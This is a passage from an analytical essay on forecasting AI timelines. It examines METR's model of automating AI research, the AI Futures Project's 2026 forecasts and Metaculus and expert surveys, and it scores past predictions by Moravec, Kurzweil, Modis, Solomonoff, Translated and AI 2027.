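Here $C$ is computing power, $S$ is the efficiency of AI methods and $H$ is the number of human researchers. The first equation gives the fraction $f$ of AI research that AI can do. This fraction follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% when effective compute, $CS$, equals $E_{50}$, and $v$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The second equation gives how fast AI methods improve. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ measure how much labour and computing power help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

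The feedback works through $1-f$. When AI does half the work, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. When AI does 99% of it, they get 100 times as much done. But the exponent $\alpha$ weakens the effect. If it were 0.3, a hundredfold increase in labour would make methods improve only about four times as fast.

The last few per cent of automation take a long time. If a tenfold increase in effective compute raises automation from 50% to 73%, going from 50% to 99% would take a 40,000-fold increase, or a little over four years at twelvefold growth per year. AI never reaches 100% on this curve, so some work is always left to people and can delay the rest.

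METR summarises the result as 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. The AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder is close, at 2031, but the agreement is weak evidence for either date because METR's model borrows its structure from the AI Futures Model and the two milestones are different. METR's model is simpler, so a critic can change each of its eight inputs in turn and see which ones the date depends on.

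### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's study of Anthropic estimated that progress had become about twice as fast, which led the AI Futures Project to publish an update on 10 November. therandomarchivist gives its title as *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. All six of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Eli Lifland's median was previously about 2030. According to thezvi, the group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

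The group named the METR report as the biggest reason. If the report is right, AI is speeding up its own development five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This is directly relevant to the December 2025 model, which predicted slower progress than its predecessor because it assumed AI would help only modestly before it fully automated coding.

The change is large but may be justified, because Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration a probability of only about 4%. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that feedback was already strong, and that the observed acceleration had a 15% chance of occurring if feedback was strong and a 1.25% chance if it wasn't. The acceleration would then have had a 4% chance overall, and seeing it should raise the forecaster's probability of strong feedback from 20% to 75%.

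thezvi complains that forecasters should have moved months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting much the same thing. He nevertheless puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome.

His caution seems right. Six forecasters responding to the same report do not independently confirm it, and METR itself considered the estimate very uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. The condition about a slowdown matters too. One of the group's extrapolations gives a 65% chance by the end of 2027, with a median of July 2027. If there were a 25% chance that companies or governments slowed development enough to prevent it, the 65% would fall to about 49%.

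### Forecasts that rest on judgement

Other forecasters use no explicit model, or combine many people's opinions, as Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute do. The institute reports separate results for AI experts and for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The next table lists the latest of these forecasts beside those from the models.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
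|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
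| Astral Codex Ten | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at office work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two dates are easy to misread. The expert panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and its median date of 2050 assumes that it does. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 50% chance only by some later date.

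Judgement can account for things that curves leave out, such as politics or an expert's experience of how research goes wrong, but it is hard to inspect, even for the person judging. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's spring update, one forecaster placed his dates between those of Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking at his numbers more closely, he withdrew the comparison and said his views were not very stable on reflection.

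### Why the dates differ by decades

Some of the spread in forecast dates comes from differences in definition. The two Metaculus questions have similar numbers of forecasters, about 1,800 and 1,900, but their dates are four years apart, and they differ mainly in what the system must do. Dates are later still when the forecast is about AI's effects instead of its abilities. Astral Codex Ten gives only an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within 10 years of being able to do 90% of them. If AGI arrives in 2034, that points to the mid-2040s for the change in employment.

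Differences in data can matter about as much. Lifland's median moved by about three years after METR's report, and the expert survey and the Metaculus figures both predate that report. People also weigh the same figures differently. Naam, who trusts success rates from inside OpenAI and Google more than benchmarks, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. By contrast, Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

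These differences still leave much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 unexplained. Part of the remainder must come from the institute's demanding definition, and the rest probably reflects how much people expect bottlenecks to hold AI back. In the December 2025 model, for example, a more pessimistic view of early help from AI accounted for a significant part of a 3-to-5-year delay.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* presents arguments on both sides. Garicano and Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Naam expects further acceleration to require exponentially more money and computing power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous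 open problem in about three years. He thinks AI's persistence and great skill will again turn up many easy improvements that people missed.

The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but researchers often need a training run that uses a lot of computing power to find out whether an idea for a better model works. Astral Codex Ten calls the pace at which AI would improve AI one of the biggest blank spots in its forecast, because nobody has observed AI research with abundant talent and relatively little computing power to test its ideas.

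## How earlier dated forecasts turned out

For decades, people have extrapolated trends to predict when AI would reach human level, and some of the dates they gave have now passed. Most early forecasts were based on computing power, which had a long, regular record when AI itself did not.

### Moravec's $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

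Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that much computing power. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the close match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction. If it were a third, the same match would have supported an estimate ten times lower.

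The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of $10^{14}$ instructions per second. Moravec doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person, so he set his threshold at that speed for $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that cheap enough hardware would arrive in the 2020s.

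The hardware Moravec forecast arrived on time. The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* gives figures, based on data collected by Ray Kurzweil, that imply $1,000 bought about $10^{14}$ operations per second in 2023. But a $1,000 computer could not do a person's intellectual work that year. Moravec's date was only for the hardware, though he also argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get better machines.

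His price threshold turned out to be irrelevant because, as he pointed out himself, people can copy what one robot has learned into others. He expected large computers "at the factory" to do the training for many cheaper machines. Since one trained system can serve millions of customers, it is worth spending far more than twenty million dollars to train it, and AI companies did so without waiting for $1,000 computers to match the brain.

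### Kurzweil's dates and Modis's milestones

Kurzweil extended the same kind of trend in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but estimated the brain's computing capacity at $10^{16}$ operations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023, and dated human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045. The 2023 projection was too high by a factor of 100, which amounts to a 10-year delay at one doubling every 18 months. *Halfway to the Singularity* projects a longer delay, with $1,000 probably buying only $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second even in 2045.

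The 2029 forecast is still unresolved, and its date falls between Metaculus's current dates for its two AGI questions. If it proves right, the trend in computing per dollar will be only part of the reason, because companies made up for the shortfall in that trend by buying far more hardware.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that faster computers would not be enough to bring about a singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought the software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate a brain, or an equivalent built from scratch. He considered a sufficient understanding unlikely by 2045. He was right that hardware alone would not be enough, but developers have since made a great deal of progress without a detailed understanding of the brain.

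Kurzweil also charted milestones from the big bang to the internet, with ever shorter gaps between them. The physicist Modis, who had collected the data for this chart, criticised it in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He had found 14 lists of milestones, but two were not independent of the others. One had come to him without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil then added the average of 13 of the lists as a fifteenth and claimed 15 independent sources.

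People also remember recent events in more detail, a problem that better sources would not remove. A historian writing in 1900 might have listed the telegraph, the telephone and the electric light as separate milestones, while a historian today might combine them into one. Both lists would show history accelerating towards the time they were written.

Modis expected growth to follow an S-curve rather than stay exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he calculated that if the exponential pattern continued, 2025 would contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century. It probably did not, on any reasonable list of milestones.

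His own forecasts had mixed results. In 2012 he wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. For the rest of the world, he forecast a ceiling of 33% within ten years. He thought another wave of growth was possible, but only after about a decade of slow growth. Today around nine in ten Americans and Europeans are online, as are well over half of people elsewhere.

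Modis had more success with AIDS in the United States. He fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, which figures from the following years confirmed. He used the same formula for the internet, and he could not have known from a good fit to the early data which ceiling would hold.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), Ray Solomonoff combined a hardware trend with feedback from AI research. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and $x$ the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If $R$ is yearly spending on AI researchers, measured against the cost of machines equal to the whole human community, then

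$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

The first equation says that money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. The second says that more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Solomonoff set $A$ at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double $x$ every four years. Combining the equations gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2} + R$$

and for any positive $R$, the community becomes infinite at a finite time. With $R$ at 1, this takes 4.6 years. Cutting the spending to a hundredth delays it only to 21.5 years.

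To date the "infinity point", Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If costs halved every four years, the price would fall to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make $R$ equal to 0.1 and put the infinity point about 11 years later, in 2036.

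He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, not as a literal prediction, but he thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. He was much less sure about the software. He thought a general theory of problem-solving, which he considered the main bottleneck, could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

The year 2036 has not come yet, but computing has already become cheaper much faster than Solomonoff assumed. With the 18-month doubling time that Moravec gives for the 1980s, the price would have reached $100 million in 2000. The higher value of $A$ would also have shortened the second stage to less than six years, putting the infinity point in about 2006. With this faster trend, Solomonoff's forecast would already have failed, because nobody had a human-level program to run on the cheap machines.

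### Translated's editing times

Translated, a company that sells machine translation, based its forecast on real work by professional translators. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* uses "time to edit", the seconds per word that these translators spend checking and correcting a machine's translation. The company had records of more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. It set the threshold for what it called a singularity at one second per word, roughly the time top translators take to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

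The average fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022. The Next Web (2023) reported that it would reach one second in around five years, while Futurism reported the company's claim as a singularity within seven years. A straight line through the two values reaches one second in about 2027. If the time falls by the same percentage every year, it does so in about 2031. The straight line reaches zero in 2031, so that trend could not continue long past one second.

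Another problem is that Translated left out sentences that translators did not change, on the grounds that they contain no information about editing time. Every remaining sentence needed correcting as well as checking, so the average time should stay above the time for checking alone, however good the machine becomes. If an improvement turns a slightly faulty sentence into a perfect one, that sentence drops out of the data.

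In *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, Translated still claims that editing time is falling in a straight line. Continuing the line from 2022 gives about 1.1 seconds per word for 2026. But the company's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* charts progress towards a "language singularity" in errors per thousand words, and its *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) compares systems by the share of translations that at least two of three professionals approve. Neither measure can be converted into seconds per word, so these results don't show whether editing time is falling as forecast.

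The translation threshold looks doubtful as a marker of the singularity. Translated had argued that solving translation would be close to producing AGI, because language requires an accurate model of reality. The company now tells business customers that the leading systems have "broadly reached" the quality threshold for translation. That is commercially useful, but no singularity in any of the usual senses has followed. Even if the company's argument is partly right, a system can translate well and still be unable to do most other jobs.

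### Scoring AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it includes numerical predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If progress continued at that rate, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. The group later revised the 65% figure upwards.

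The AI-2027 scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. According to the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 80% by August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% at the end of September. The post calls this remarkably close, though the forecast covered just a few months.

OpenAI later found faulty tests in the benchmark, so even a perfect programmer might not have reached 85%. A small miss is therefore weak evidence that coding ability was behind schedule.

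The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. In discussing the grading, the AI Futures Project explained that it had made the estimate before seeing METR's study of programmers, some of whom worked more slowly with AI tools. By late 2025, it thought the speed-up had reached roughly the level it had originally assumed for early 2025. By November 2026, after the period the grading covered, the group considered the speed-up to be ahead of the scenario.

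Other forecasters have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert on its panel underestimated progress on benchmarks. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons also looks too low. Averaging forecasts might have worked better than trusting either group, since the people who expected fast progress were too optimistic about 2025 and the typical expert was too pessimistic.

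The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also makes short-range forecasts, about ten each year for the following year. It has graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The rate is hard to interpret without the probability that the forecasters gave each prediction. Getting half right is impressive if each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, but poor if each had an 80% chance.

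Forecasts of benchmark scores also need to be compared with simple extrapolation. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to capability scores that came close to the following year's results, so an expert who did equally well added nothing to it. Experts are more useful if they can anticipate a change in the rate of progress, such as the one that came with reasoning models.

### Always twenty years away

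Short-range forecasts are scored every year, but the recorded predictions of human-level AI are mostly dates that could not be checked for decades. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 such predictions. They found that experts contradicted each other considerably and that the most common prediction was for AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

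Forecasters who always put AGI twenty years away could be holding a consistent belief, even if they seem to have learned nothing. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Their median wait is 20 years, and if AGI still hasn't arrived a decade later, their median wait is still 20 years. But someone who had held this view since AI research began in 1956 would have given only about a 9% chance of going 70 years without AGI, so the belief would have become harder to defend.

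Public predictions may also overrepresent optimists, who have more reason to announce a date. Most computer scientists in a 1970s survey correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this finding was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how they built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The correction removes this evidence against expertise in forecasting AI, but it doesn't show that experts' dates are accurate.

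According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that a hoped-for technology will arrive at the latest date they could still live to see it. A 30-year-old should then expect to wait about 50 years for AI, and a 60-year-old about 20, so age and predicted waiting time should be strongly negatively correlated. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found a correlation of only −0.017 in a collection of AI predictions. Even with a hundred predictions, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction. The law therefore probably doesn't hold for human-level AI, unless some other effect is hiding it, though people's hopes may still bias their predictions in other ways.

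In later work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Armstrong and Sotala examined five famous predictions, including some of Kurzweil's. They conclude in the abstract that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. One reason to prefer models, even when they fail, is that critics can test their assumptions. For example, a critic can put a faster hardware trend into Solomonoff's equations and see what changes, which isn't possible with a date that comes from intuition.

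### Next year's score and the date of the event

The good results so far are for forecasts a few months or a year ahead. They don't show that forecasts of a transformative event by the same people, or from the same curves, would be accurate. An error in the expected pace of progress also throws the date off by more the further ahead the forecast looks. If progress is only 65% as fast as expected, a milestone due in one year arrives about six months late, but one due in ten years arrives more than five years late. A long-range forecast can also fail because it has the wrong threshold, as Moravec's and Translated's did, and predicting the next score doesn't test the threshold.

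Forecasters on Metaculus have moved their dates for AGI both earlier and later over the years. That is reasonable, because they should respond to evidence in both directions, and because the median moves later as years pass without the event. But neither of the site's two main AGI questions has resolved, so we can't yet tell how accurate the dates are, however often forecasters revise them.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an early assessment of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It grades three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. "On track" is a judgement about progress so far, and most of the forecasts in this history looked on track for years.

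Until a transformative event happens, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. Good's estimate that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century has failed. A forecast of 2050 can't be shown to be too early until that year has passed. Early forecasters therefore look worse than late ones, even if their reasoning was just as good. If AGI arrived in 2028, forecasters who had put most of their probability after 2040 would have the worse record.
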